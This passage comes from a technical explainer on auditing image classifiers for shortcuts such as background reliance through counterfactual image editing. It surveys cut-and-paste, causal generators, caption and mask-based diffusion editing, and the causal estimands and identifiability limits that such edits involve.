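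So visible seams probably do not explain the decline, though other mismatches might. Bersch and colleagues varied each object's brightness and colour slightly at random, without matching them to the scene, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a mismatch in meaning from other mismatches between object and scene. They used inpainting to remove the original objects, but a person supervised it and inspected every background, because automatic inpainting often left repeated textures or pieces of the object behind.

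Pasting the object back where it came from is a more direct control. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, did this with 800 animals and vehicles from COCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. The resulting picture differs from the original only by the blending and one extra resizing. Li excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than eight out of 800. Two of 20 classifiers failed this check on the first set of photographs, and six failed on a second set. The check counts net changes, so a classifier passes if pasting makes 30 correct answers wrong and 30 wrong answers correct.

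Li's data also show how much the result depends on what replaces the original background. Averaged over 20 classifiers, horses scored 9.0 points lower on grass, 8.6 points lower on the sea and 0.8 points lower among trees than the same horses on plain grey. Grass therefore looks harmful compared with grey or trees but neutral compared with the sea, so an auditor who reports "the effect of grass" has to say what the alternative was.

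### A generator that knows the causes

Cutting and pasting works for attributes with an outline, but it cannot make a face older or make a cow's shadow fall correctly on a dune. For such edits, one can train neural networks to approximate the unknown functions h, which turns causes into attributes, and g, which turns attributes into pixels, and then follow Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction.

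A single attribute shows how the steps work. Sand reflects more light than grass, so a cow's belly looks brighter on a beach. Suppose a model has learned from labelled photographs that

brightness = 0.3 + 0.2 × sand + u

where sand is 1 or 0 and u is noise that averages zero. In the photograph, the cow stands on grass and its belly has brightness 0.35.

1. Abduction solves the equation for the noise: u = 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.05.
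2. Action sets sand to 1.
3. Prediction computes the new brightness from the same noise: 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.55.

The average belly on sand has brightness 0.5. This cow's belly gets 0.55 because the cow was slightly brighter than expected on grass, and the calculation keeps that difference.

In 2020, Nick Pawlowski, Daniel Coelho de Castro and Ben Glocker extended the procedure to whole images, calling the result deep structural causal models. For single numbers such as age, they used invertible functions, which recover the noise exactly when run backwards, as in the example. An image has too many pixels for this to be practical, so they had a second network estimate a compact code for the image, then recovered the remaining detail exactly, given that code. They tried the method on handwritten digits, where stroke thickness affects brightness, and on brain scans, where age and sex affect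 the volume of the brain and of its fluid-filled cavities. Raising the age in the brain model enlarges the cavities because an equation in the model links the two.

The image networks of that time produced small or blurry pictures. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) produces sharper ones by attaching the causal equations to a ready-made diffusion model. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and a caption, and removes the noise in many small steps until it has a picture. DDIM, a way of taking those steps without randomness, can also run backwards, from a photograph to the noise that would have produced it. Causal-Adapter uses this backward process, called inversion, as the abduction step.

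The diffusion model itself stays frozen. A smaller trainable network beside it feeds in the attributes, each of which follows an equation of the form

yᵢ = fᵢ(parents of yᵢ) + uᵢ

The parents are the attributes that directly cause yᵢ. The user has to specify them, and training only estimates the functions. To edit a photograph, the program inverts it to recover its noise, sets the chosen attribute, recomputes everything downstream of it and regenerates the picture from the same noise. If the user specifies that age affects beards and baldness, making a face older can change both.

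*Causal-Adapter* reports large improvements over earlier methods, including up to 91% lower attribute error on synthetic pictures of a pendulum and an 87% better realism score on brain scans. The realism score compares generated and real scans as groups. The smallest gain the paper lists is 4%, also on brain scans, for minimality, which concerns how little an edit changes beyond what it needs to. Minimality is the measure closest to an auditor's premise that nothing else changed. None of these scores shows that the noise recovered by inversion is the noise that really went into the photograph.

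For the cow, this approach would need photographs labeled with the ground and anything it affects. Any attribute the user lists separately, such as the breed, stays fixed unless the list of causes makes it depend on the ground. The shadow could have its own equation, or the image network could draw it from what it has learned about sand. In the second case, the network may also have learned that cows on sand look different in other ways.

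### Changing the caption

Most auditors have neither labels nor a list of causes. Text-guided editing replaces both with a sentence. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated the whole process:

1. A captioning network describes the photograph in at least 20 words.
2. A language model changes one element of the caption. This can be the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the kind of picture, such as a sculpture instead of a photo.
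3. The editor inverts the photograph to noise, using the original caption.
4. The diffusion model regenerates the picture from that noise with the new caption.

For the second step, Prabhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 produce about 600 examples of such changes and used them to train a smaller language model.

Changing one word in a caption can change the whole picture, so two further techniques keep the result close to the original. The first deals with an amplification that diffusion models rely on. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the caption and once with an empty caption, and exaggerates the difference so that the caption has more influence. The exaggeration also magnifies small inversion errors, and a regenerated photograph can drift away from the original. Null-text inversion corrects the drift by adjusting the code for the empty caption at every step k, to minimise

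‖zₖ₋₁ − S(ẑₖ, ∅ₖ, c)‖²

Here zₖ₋₁ is the partly noisy picture recorded while the photograph was being turned into noise, S is one step of noise removal, ẑₖ is the current partly noisy picture, ∅ₖ is the adjustable code and c is the caption. After this correction, generating from the original caption nearly reproduces the original photograph.

The second technique, prompt-to-prompt, reuses the model's internal attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to the words and to one another. The editor preserves the layout by copying the original picture's maps into the new one for some fraction of the steps. Prabhu and colleagues note that large changes, for example to the background or the weather, need a small fraction. The method therefore holds the least fixed in edits such as changing grass to sand.

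Filters then discard poor edits. Before generating images, the program rejects a caption if the changed words are too similar in meaning to the correct label or to the words they replaced. It then generates images with several attention fractions and uses CLIP to check that the picture changed in the same direction as the caption. The edited picture must also fit the new caption better than the old one. Prabhu and colleagues judged 89% of the changes in a sample of 500 captions to be of the intended kind.

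They tested the method on pictures from 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to depend on context. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Classifier | Original | Reconstructed, same caption | One random word changed | LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNext | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
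| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Classifiers lose almost no accuracy on the reconstructions, so inversion alone does not explain the drops of 4 to 8 points on the edited pictures. In one example, a ResNet-50 no longer recognised a dog sled after the editor turned the huskies into schnauzers.

However, the drops are not average effects over pairs of original and edited pictures. The program makes several edits of each photograph and then filters them, so some photographs may contribute several edited pictures and others none, while the comparison figure is the average over all the originals. If the filters keep more edits of easy photographs than of hard ones, the drop will be too small. If they keep more edits of hard ones, it will be too large. Averaging within each photograph first and leaving out photographs with no surviving edits would solve the problem.

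Prabhu and colleagues compared kinds of edit by the average absolute change in the score for the correct class, which was highest for background edits. An absolute value counts a rise and a fall alike, so random disturbances from the editor add up instead of cancelling. If an edit raises half the scores by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1, the average effect is zero but the average absolute change is 0.1. The high average for background edits may partly reflect such disturbances, because these edits redraw a large part of the picture. Fifteen volunteers who rated 50 of the edited pictures also gave background edits the lowest marks for success, 3.3 out of 5, because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region.

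### Why masks are needed

Kumar, Pertzov and colleagues (2025, *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*) trained a diffusion model on 170,333 chest X-rays, edited X-rays with LANCE's caption-based method and compared the results with those of a causal generator. The caption edits stayed closer to the originals on most measures and produced the requested changes more reliably. The comparison slightly favours the caption edits because their resolution was 512 × 512 pixels, while the causal generator's was only 192 × 192.

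When Kumar and colleagues changed the caption to say that the heart was no longer enlarged, the pacemaker disappeared too, though other devices in the chest remained. Pacemakers often occur with enlarged hearts, and the model had learned this association even though the captions mentioned only "support devices". A classifier that relies on pacemakers would change its answer on such a pair, and the auditor would attribute the change to the heart. A causal generator lets the user specify that the heart's size does not affect the pacemaker, but a caption offers no way to do this, so the edit can also change whatever went with the edited words in the training data.

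A mask limits that spread by location. The editor marks the region that may change and, after each step of noise removal, restores everything else:

z ← m · z_new + (1 − m) · z_original

Here z is the unfinished image at that step, and m is 1 inside the region. The formula is the same cut and paste operation, applied dozens of times during generation instead of once at the end, so that the model can fit the new content to its surroundings.

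Fernando Pérez-García, Sam Bond-Taylor and colleagues introduced RadEdit in 2023 because unmasked editors made mistakes of this kind on chest X-rays. Their main concern was that disease and treatment occur together. If an editor removes a collapsed lung and the chest drain with it, the image can't be used to test whether a classifier relies on the drain. A single mask around the lung would preserve the drain, but it would also keep everything else outside the mask fixed, so the new lung may not match the tissue just beyond the mask.

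RadEdit therefore uses two masks. The new caption takes full effect only inside the first, and the editor restores the original content inside the second at every step. The area outside both masks can change to keep the image coherent. To produce an X-ray with a drain but no collapsed lung, an auditor can put the lung in the first mask and the drain in the second. The method protects only what someone has outlined, so it would have preserved the pacemaker only if the auditor had thought to outline it.

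### Instructions instead of captions

With the editors that became common in 2025 and 2026, the user supplies a picture and a request in plain language. The user doesn't have to write a caption or tune a fraction, and usually doesn't have to draw a mask. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) automates the request. It finds attributes that often appear with a class in the training data, for example "woman" with "young" in a collection of faces, then sends an existing editor an instruction such as "Turn this young person into a young man while keeping other attributes unchanged."

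The last five words of the instruction serve the same purpose as the inferred noise, the attention maps and the masks in the other methods, but nothing in the procedure enforces them. Many of these editors also start from fresh noise and use the original picture as a reference while generating, so there is no abduction step, and the same request can give a different picture each time. An auditor can therefore make several edits of each photograph and check how much the classifier's score varies among them.

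Seo and colleagues use the edited pictures as extra training data, mixed with the originals because a set of edits alone could introduce new biases. A few flawed pictures matter little in training. In an audit, however, a recurring flaw, such as smoother skin in every edited face, becomes part of the estimated effect.

### Grass to sand, three ways

The photograph shows a cow on a sunny pasture, with its shadow on the grass and some blades in front of its hooves. The methods would be expected to treat it as follows:

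| Method | Shadow | Edge of the cow | Light on the cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut and paste | Lost with the grass | Sharp seam, possible green fringe | Still that of the pasture |
| Causal generator | Redrawn | Redrawn | Redrawn; can follow the ground |
| Caption edit, no mask | Redrawn | Redrawn; the cow's shape may shift | Redrawn |
| Caption edit, cow masked | Redrawn | Old cow meets new sand | Mostly that of the pasture |
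| Instruction edit | Redrawn | Redrawn | Redrawn |

Cutting and pasting changes the cow least and the scene most. The pasted cow seems to float slightly because it casts no shadow, and its hooves may look cut off where grass used to cover them. Suppose the classifier gives the original image a score of 0.94, the cow pasted onto sand 0.41, and the same cow pasted onto a different pasture 0.84. The drop of 0.10 on the new pasture is mostly due to the pasting, including the missing shadow. The further drop of 0.43 on sand estimates the effect of changing the ground better than the full drop of 0.53 does, as long as the green fringe around the cow matters little.

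Methods that redraw the cow can give it a proper shadow and warmer light from below, but the auditor then has to check that it is still the same cow. Masking the cow keeps it unchanged, but its belly is still lit as if it were standing on grass when the ground is now sand. RadEdit's approach would use one mask to protect the body and another to mark the ground for editing. A narrow band around the legs would be in neither mask, so the editor could draw the shadow and the contact between hooves and sand there.

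Pasting and masked editing introduce different errors, so it is useful to run both. If pasting gives a drop of 0.43 and masked editing gives 0.40, a seam or a misplaced shadow is unlikely to explain either drop. If masked editing gives 0.10, at least one of the methods is measuring something besides the ground, and the auditor can look at the pairs where the two results differ most to find out which.

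## Which causal effect an edit estimates

Running a classifier on a set of edited pairs gives one score difference for each photograph. Auditors then summarize these differences in a single number, but several such numbers are called "the effect of the attribute". They can differ even if the editor makes no mistakes, and some require stronger assumptions than others about the world that produced the photographs.

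### Several summaries of the same pairs

Let D be the individual effect of grass on a photograph's score, f(X(1)) − f(X(0)). Suppose an auditor has four photographs of cows and a perfect image editor, and the classifier labels a photograph "cow" when its score is above 0.5. The pale cows stand out better on grass and the dark ones on sand.

| Photograph on file | Score on grass | Score on sand | D |
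|---|---|---|---|
| Pale cow, on grass | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Pale cow, on grass | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Dark cow, on sand | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Dark cow, on sand | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The auditor could report any of the following:

- The average effect, E[D], is 0.
- The effect on images that have the attribute, E[D | A=1], is +0.2, and the effect on images that lack it, E[D | A=0], is −0.2.
- The mean absolute effect, E[|D|], is 0.2.
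- The flip rate is the share of photographs whose label changes, P(ŷ(1) ≠ ŷ(0)), where ŷ(a) is the label the classifier gives to X(a). Two of the four labels change, so it is 50%.

Many auditors have only one kind of edit available. If the editor can erase grass but not add it, the auditor will work through the photographs taken on grass and find an effect of +0.2. An auditor who can only add grass will find −0.2. The average effect combines the two groups according to their size:

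E[D] = P(A=1) × E[D | A=1] + P(A=0) × E[D | A=0]

If three quarters of the photographs showed grass, the average effect would be 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = +0.1, even though the classifier and the kinds of cow were the same.

The flip rate depends on the threshold as well as on the scores. At a threshold of 0.8, the label would change only for the pale cow that scores 0.9 on grass, and the flip rate would fall to 25%. At a threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.99 to 0.55 doesn't change the label, but a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 does.

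Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, measured effects on labels in CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs. They trained a classifier to predict the label "attractive", which comes with the collection, and built an image generator that changes hair and skin colour. They summarised the results by net flips:

P(ŷ(0)=0, ŷ(1)=1) − P(ŷ(0)=1, ŷ(1)=0)

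This is the average effect computed from the label (0 or 1) instead of the score. Dash and colleagues edited only faces that lacked the attribute, so their figures are effects on images that lack it. For comparison, they also mirrored and brightened the photographs.

| Change to the photograph | Labels that flipped | Net flips towards "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 7.3% | −0.9 points |
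| Brighter | 19.2% | −0.1 points |
| Black hair | 10.3% | +1.8 points |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | +15.8 points |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | +16.4 points |

Brightening the picture flips the label about as often as black hair and pale skin do together. The net flips are close to zero, though, because almost exactly as many faces gained the label as lost it. Net flips are the right measure for the one-directional bias that Dash and colleagues were looking for, but they don't show that the classifier clearly responds to brightness.

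They also argue that a classifier with zero net flips satisfies counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues' criterion for a fair decision. This is true for a single image, but over a collection, flips in opposite directions cancel, as the brightness row shows. They retrained the classifier with a penalty on the squared difference between its outputs for the two images of each pair. This penalty is stricter than the net flip measure because it discourages changes in either direction. Net flips for black hair and pale skin fell from 15.9 points to 3.2, and accuracy barely changed (82.3% against 82.6%). They give no flip rate for the retrained classifier, so some of that improvement could come from flips that now cancel.

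### Should the hair turn grey?

The model so far assumes that intervening on A does not change the other attributes. That is reasonable for grass, which does not change a cow's breed. It is less reasonable for age, because people's hair tends to turn grey as they get older. An auditor who edits a face to look older could keep the hair colour or turn it grey, and the two edits measure different effects.

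Let A=1 mean old and A=0 young, and let H(a) be the hair colour the person would have at age a. The function g again turns attributes into pixels. B stands for the remaining attributes and e for the noise.

- Total effect: f(g(1, H(1), B, e)) − f(g(0, H(0), B, e))
- Direct effect: f(g(1, H(0), B, e)) − f(g(0, H(0), B, e))

The total effect of age includes the effect of hair changing with age, while the direct effect is the effect of changing age but keeping the hair the person had when young. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the effect of age through hair.

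Suppose two classifiers predict attractiveness. The first subtracts 0.3 from the score if the hair is grey and does not respond to any other sign of age. The second subtracts 0.12 if the skin looks old and does not respond to hair. If ageing turns the hair grey in 40% of the people in the test set, the average total effect of age is −0.12 for both classifiers (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12), so an auditor could not tell them apart from the total effect alone. The average direct effect is 0 for the first and −0.12 for the second.

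Dash and colleagues made each kind of edit. For hair and skin colour, they assumed that no attribute causes another, so changing one left the others as they were. For age, they assumed that getting older makes grey hair, a receding hairline and glasses more likely, and used the training photographs to estimate by how much. When they made young faces old and let these three attributes change too, net flips were −13.6 points. When they made old faces young, net flips were +8.7 points, which is −8.7 when the sign is reversed to give the effect of ageing. The size of the effect of ageing therefore depends on which faces the auditor starts from.

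They report no age edit with hair, hairline and glasses held fixed, so it is unknown how much of the 13.6 points comes from the rest of the face. A substantial part may come from changes to the hairline, because baldness was the attribute that most strongly pushed this classifier towards "not attractive". Dash and colleagues left gender out of the analysis because including its effects would have meant modeling social conventions that vary. They describe an earlier graph in which gender causes smiling as problematic.

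Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, formally define what a causally consistent edit should do. Their example is a collection of faces in which most of the older people are men and most of the younger ones are women. An editing model trained on these faces may turn a woman into a man when asked to age her. A consistent edit keeps her gender, because age does not cause gender. It also turns hair grey as often as real ageing does, because age affects hair colour.

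Like the model of the cow pictures, theirs first produces the labelled attributes, here gender, age and hair colour, and then the image. The second step also adds features that nobody labelled, such as wrinkles or a smile. Pan and Bareinboim assume that anyone can read the labelled attributes off the finished image. The correct edit of image i to age a is then a random draw from

P(I(a) | I = i)

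where I(a) is the image that would have arisen at age a. In general this is a whole distribution of pictures, because the photograph of a young man does not settle whether his hair would have turned grey.

### What to do with the other attributes

An editor needs some rule for the attributes that the auditor did not ask to change. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, compared three:

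- Deterministic conditioning keeps every other attribute at its old value.
- Undirected conditioning redraws every attribute that is statistically associated with the one that changed.
- Causal conditioning redraws only the attributes that lie downstream of it in a causal graph, which the user supplies.

The deterministic rule is meant to estimate the direct effect, the causal rule the total effect, and the undirected rule neither. In a collection where side views and grass tend to occur together, the undirected rule would turn more cows side-on whenever it added grass, which would bring the confounding back.

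Ibrahim and colleagues first tested the rules on handwritten digits with five attributes: the digit, its thickness, its brightness, its colour and the background colour. They wrote the causal equations themselves, for four graphs, so they could check whether the attributes in an edited image were plausible under the true process. In one graph, the digit determines both colours. There, the deterministic rule wrongly left the colours unchanged when they changed the digit, and the undirected rule wrongly altered the digit when they changed a colour. The causal rule was best or statistically tied for best in every test.

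Ibrahim and colleagues then reversed the arrows in the graph they gave the causal model and kept the data the same. The model lost its advantage and matched the worse of the other two rules in each case. They call this an extreme case, since a user would rarely get every arrow backwards.

Nobody knows the true equations for real chest X-rays, so Ibrahim and colleagues assumed that age makes pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) more likely and that both reduce lung volume. When they added or removed an effusion, the patient's estimated age changed by an average of 9.7 years under the undirected rule, 3.5 under the deterministic rule and 3.8 under the causal rule. The two smaller changes are probably largely errors by the program that estimated the ages, because its estimates were off by about three years even when the edit set the age.

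They also used the edited X-rays as extra training data. They selected the original images so that effusion was correlated with the patient's sex, then added synthetic images to restore the balance. They measured the effusion classifiers trained on this data by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Averaged over all settings, the AUC was 78.9% without synthetic images. Adding edited images raised it to 79.8% with the deterministic rule, 81.5% with the undirected rule and 81.7% with the causal rule. The difference between the undirected and causal rules is too small to be meaningful. All three rules did about equally well when every training image had its labels, and the graph helped mainly when many labels were missing.

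The undirected rule did have a clear drawback. The gap in the classifiers' AUC between age groups shrank least with undirected images. The rule had made the synthetic healthy patients younger and the sick ones older, which strengthened a correlation already present in the data.

From these results, Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that causal conditioning is worth the extra effort when the graph is right, and that a user who is unsure of the graph may do better with one of the other two methods. For an audit, the deterministic rule seems the safer of those two, since undirected edits change causes along with their effects. The researchers tested synthetic images only in training, and leave stress tests of trained classifiers to future work.

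### Two worlds with the same photographs

Even with the right causal graph, there may be no way to tell which edit is correct. A quantity is identifiable if all models that fit the data and the stated assumptions give it the same value. Many questions about individual images are not identifiable, and this can happen even when the image has only one pixel.

Let X be the pixel's brightness relative to mid-grey, so that positive values are light and negative ones dark. A coin toss sets A to 0 or 1, and U is noise from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero. Consider two models of how the picture arises:

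- Plain model: X = U, whatever A is.
- Mirror model: X = U when A=0, and X = −U when A=1.

The standard normal distribution is symmetric around zero, so −U has the same distribution as U. In both models, the pixel therefore follows that distribution whether A is 0 or 1, and no number of photographs could distinguish the models. An experiment that randomized A would not help either, because the coin toss already makes A random.

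Now take a photograph with A=0 and x = 1.3, and ask what it would have been with A=1. Abduction, which recovers the noise from the picture, gives U = 1.3 in both models. After A changes to 1, the plain model gives 1.3 and the mirror model gives −1.3. Suppose a classifier answers "light" whenever X is above 0:

| | Plain model | Mirror model |
|---|---|---|
| The image x = 1.3 after setting A=1 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
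| Share labelled "light" under do(A=0) | 50% | 50% |
| Share labelled "light" under do(A=1) | 50% | 50% |
| Average effect on the label | 0 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 0% | 100% |

The average effect needs only the two shares, which the data determine. The flip rate depends on how pictures with A=1 are paired with pictures with A=0, and the data contain no information about that pairing. Any flip rate in between is possible. For example, if setting A=1 mirrored a random 30% of pictures and left the rest unchanged, the photographs would again look the same and the flip rate would be 30%.

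The data do set limits on the flip rate. If p₀ and p₁ are the shares of images with the positive label under do(A=0) and do(A=1), then

|p₁ − p₀| ≤ flip rate ≤ min(p₀ + p₁, 2 − p₀ − p₁)

If both shares are 50%, the flip rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, as in the table. If the classifier gives a rare label to 2% of images without the attribute and 3% of images with it, the flip rate must be between 1% and 5%. An average effect of 0.4 on the label means that at least 40% of the labels flip.

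### What Pan and Bareinboim prove

Pan and Bareinboim show that the one-pixel problem is general. Images and their labels almost never determine what the images would have looked like had an attribute been different, even when the auditor also knows the correct causal graph. The paper allows the functions in the model to take any form. An editor can reproduce the collection of photographs perfectly and still give wrong edits.

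One reason is that unlabelled features can respond to an edit in unknown ways. Suppose half of all people smile in photographs, whatever their age. In one model, a coin toss decides whether a person smiles, and ageing the person does not change it. In another, ageing always reverses whether the person smiles. This is the mirror model with a smile in place of a bright pixel. Both models produce the same photographs and are consistent with the same graph.

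Labelled attributes can have the same problem. In their example data, 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair. How often would a young man without grey hair have it if he were old? Pan and Bareinboim give three models that reproduce the data exactly:

| How hair colour arises | Chance that his hair turns grey |
|---|---|
| Hair colour when old is unrelated to hair colour when young | 40% |
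| Anyone who is grey when young would also be grey when old | 25% |
| A hidden factor sets both age and hair colour, and age itself does nothing | 0% |

Knowing that age causes grey hair rules out the last model but leaves the other two. The two percentages determine the possible range. If all the young people were old, 40% of them would have grey hair. At most 20 of those 40 points can come from people who are already grey, so at least 20 must come from the 80% who are not, or a quarter of that group. At the other extreme, all 40 points come from that group, or half of it. So between 25% and 50% of the young people without grey hair would have it if they were old, and more photographs would not narrow this range.

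Since the exact answer is out of reach, Pan and Bareinboim settle for edits that stay within such ranges. The user lists the attributes that matter, and a generator counts as consistent if it reproduces the data and changes each listed attribute about as often as some model with the right graph allows. An editor that turned the man's hair grey in 30% of edits would be acceptable, and one that did so in 10% would not. Age has no effect on gender, so the range for gender is a single value, and the man must remain a man in 100% of edits. The guarantee covers only labelled attributes on the list, so an editor could reverse every smile and still pass if smiling were not listed.

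### Assumptions that make the answer unique

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, identify conditions under which the data determine the counterfactual image. They start with a case with one variable, brightness, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 without the attribute and between 1 and 2 with it. Two rules that fit these data give different counterfactuals for a picture that has brightness 0.8 without the attribute. If the attribute adds 1 to every picture's brightness, the picture would have had brightness 1.8 with it. If the attribute instead changes brightness U to 2 − U, the picture would have had brightness 1.2.

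The answers 1.8 and 1.2 differ in how the picture ranks by brightness. At 0.8, the picture is brighter than 80% of the pictures without the attribute. At 1.8, it is brighter than 80% of those with the attribute, but at 1.2 it is brighter than only 20% of them. If changing the attribute never alters the ranking, 1.8 is the only possible answer. In the one-pixel example, this assumption selects the plain model, because a pixel at 1.3 is brighter than about 90% of pixels and has to keep that rank when the attribute changes.

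Images have many pixels and cannot be put in a single order. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use a condition that works for lists of numbers. If T(x) is the edited version of x, then any two images x₁ and x₂ must satisfy

(T(x₁) − T(x₂)) · (x₁ − x₂) > 0

The dot means multiplying the differences pixel by pixel and adding up the products. The condition roughly requires the edited versions of two pictures to differ in the same way as the originals. For example, two photographs might show the same face, one smiling and one not. If ageing reversed the smile, the difference between them would change sign and the sum would be negative, so the condition rules out the smile-reversing model.

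For a world without hidden confounding, their theorem needs the following:

1. The noise is independent of the attributes that affect the image.
2. The noise has as many dimensions as the image, and both are spread smoothly, without gaps, over a bounded region.
3. The function that turns noise into images is an optimal transport map, which means that it moves the noise to the images with the least total squared distance.

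There is then only one such function for each value of the attributes, and running it backwards and forwards gives one counterfactual for each image. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues extend the result to confounded cases where the data include a suitable extra variable, such as one that accounts for the confounding or one that affects the image only through the attribute.

This is consistent with Pan and Bareinboim, who allow any function, including the mirror model. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues exclude such functions by assumption. The photographs cannot confirm the assumption, because both kinds of model fit them equally well, so it has to come from knowledge of how the attribute works. It is plausible for many attributes, but some reverse the order. For example, a watch dial with luminous paint looks darker than white paper by day and brighter at night, so a day-to-night edit that kept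 the ranking would wrongly show the dial as darker than the paper.

The method works well in cases where the correct answer is known. In one test, a point on an ellipse stands in for the image, the attribute is the point's angle, and the noise is the shape of the ellipse. Given one point, the model must predict where the same ellipse passes at every other angle. Its average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for an earlier method under the same conditions.

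The correct answer is not known for chest X-rays, so De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues could check only whether the edits had the requested properties. For example, they compared how well a program recognised the patient's race on edited and on real X-rays. After edits to race, the AUC differed by 0.05 percentage points, against 8.64 for an earlier method. The researchers stress that such checks do not establish causal validity. Their results also suggest that the assumptions may not hold for chest X-rays. The version that assumes no hidden confounding did worse on edits to the disease than a version without the optimal transport step. They suggest that this may be due either to confounding or to a poor approximation of the transport map.

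### The effect that reveals a shortcut

Whether a classifier relies on a shortcut is a question about f, which makes it easier to answer than the results on identifiability suggest. Suppose the one-pixel picture gains a second pixel, white when A=1 and black when A=0, and the classifier still answers "light" when X is above 0, without reading the new pixel. If the auditor changes that pixel and leaves X alone, no label changes, whichever model is true, so the direct effect of A is zero for every picture. The flip rate of 100% in the mirror model arises because setting A=1 also reverses X, which the classifier does read, so it doesn't show that the classifier relies on A.

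To measure a direct effect, the auditor needs two pictures that differ in the named attribute and in nothing else that affects the score. The auditor does not need to know whether the world would have produced the edited picture from the same noise. An old face with youthful brown hair is a valid test image even if ageing would have turned that person's hair grey. The auditor still has to show that the edit changed the attribute and nothing else that affects the score, but can do so by examining the pictures, without choosing between causal models that fit the same data.

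Some questions call for the total effect rather than the direct effect. Suppose software that screens job applicants marks down grey hair. An auditor who aged the faces but held hair colour fixed would find no effect of age, although older applicants would lose out. Dash and colleagues argue for including downstream changes in fairness tests for this reason. The total effect answers the question "would this person have been rejected had they been older?", but the auditor then has to defend a causal graph and accept that the answer may be only a range. The total effect is misleading for finding shortcuts, because it attributes to age the classifier's response to hair colour. An auditor can serve both purposes by editing each face in three ways: changing age with hair colour fixed, changing only hair colour, and changing both.

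Holding "everything else" fixed also has limits, because an edit can't make a face look older while keeping the same hair, skin and wrinkles. Some features are part of what it means to look old, and others are consequences of age that the auditor can hold fixed. Deciding which are which takes judgement, as it does for the shadow on the grass, so a report of a direct effect should list what the edit was allowed to change. For example, stating that an age edit could change wrinkles but not hair is precise enough for someone else to repeat the test.

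The auditor usually knows in advance which way a shortcut should push the score. For example, grass should raise the score for "cow". The average direct effect, which keeps its sign, is therefore a better summary than the mean absolute effect, which also counts random disturbances from the editor.

This average is more useful when computed separately for cow photographs with the grass removed and for other photographs with grass added. Removing grass tests whether the classifier misses cows without it, and adding grass tests whether it detects cows that are not there. Pooling the two groups can hide an error that occurs mainly in one. For example, a close-up of a cow might get a cow score of 0.99 on grass and 0.98 on sand because the cow alone is enough, while a horse's cow score might rise from 0.05 to 0.45 when grass is added.

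The flip rate is a useful check on the average effect. For the pale and dark cows, the average was zero but half the labels flipped. A classifier that shows this pattern does respond to the ground, provided repeated edits of the same photographs give consistent results. But the pattern does not look like a learned link between grass and cows, so the auditor would do better to look next at the contrast between the animal and its background.

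## Whether an edit changes the attribute it names

A grass effect of +0.2 means little if the edited pictures do not show grass. The easiest attribute to check is a plain background colour. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a shoe classifier responds to the white background of a shop's product photographs. The auditor can set every pixel outside the shoe's outline to one shade of blue, then read the pixel values back to confirm the edit. Another auditor who knows the colour code can repeat the test exactly.

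Even a colour edit is narrower than its name. "Blue" includes navy and sky blue, and the auditor has tested only one shade. Reporting the colour code solves this, but an attribute such as grass has no equivalent code.

### Which grass?

"Grass" can mean a mown lawn, a flowering meadow or a pasture that has dried to yellow. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with treatments that come in several versions. The title question of Hernán's *Does water kill?* (2016) is too vague to answer, and he advises adding details "until no meaningful vagueness remains". Lundberg (2019), in a set of lecture slides called *Versions of Treatment*, makes the question more precise step by step, using the London cholera epidemic of 1854. The final question is whether a swig of fresh water from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September kills, compared with drinking only from other pumps, if there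 is no rehydration treatment when diarrhoea starts.

The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives an example in which the effect of a change depends on how it is made. A man, Zeus, gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but has none before 50 if he gains it by eating more. "The effect of gaining 20 kilograms" is therefore not a single quantity. An image classifier is simpler in this respect because it receives only the picture. Two editors that produce identical pixels have made the same version of grass, even if their methods differ.

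VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2013, add the version to the notation. For images, let X(1, k) be the picture with grass of kind k. The versions don't matter if

f(X(1, k)) = f(X(1, k′))

for every picture and every two kinds k and k′. In medicine, this is hard to establish. *Causal Inference* gives the example of running clockwise or anticlockwise around a park. Experts agree that the direction makes no difference to health, but later research could prove them wrong. An auditor can test the equation by making several kinds of grass for the same photograph and comparing the scores.

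Suppose the scores differ, and two editors respond to the request "put the cow on grass" with different mixtures:

| Kind of grass | Effect on the cow score | Share, editor 1 | Share, editor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mown lawn | +0.30 | 60% | 10% |
| Flowering meadow | +0.20 | 30% | 30% |
| Dry pasture | −0.05 | 10% | 60% |
| Average effect | | +0.235 | +0.06 |

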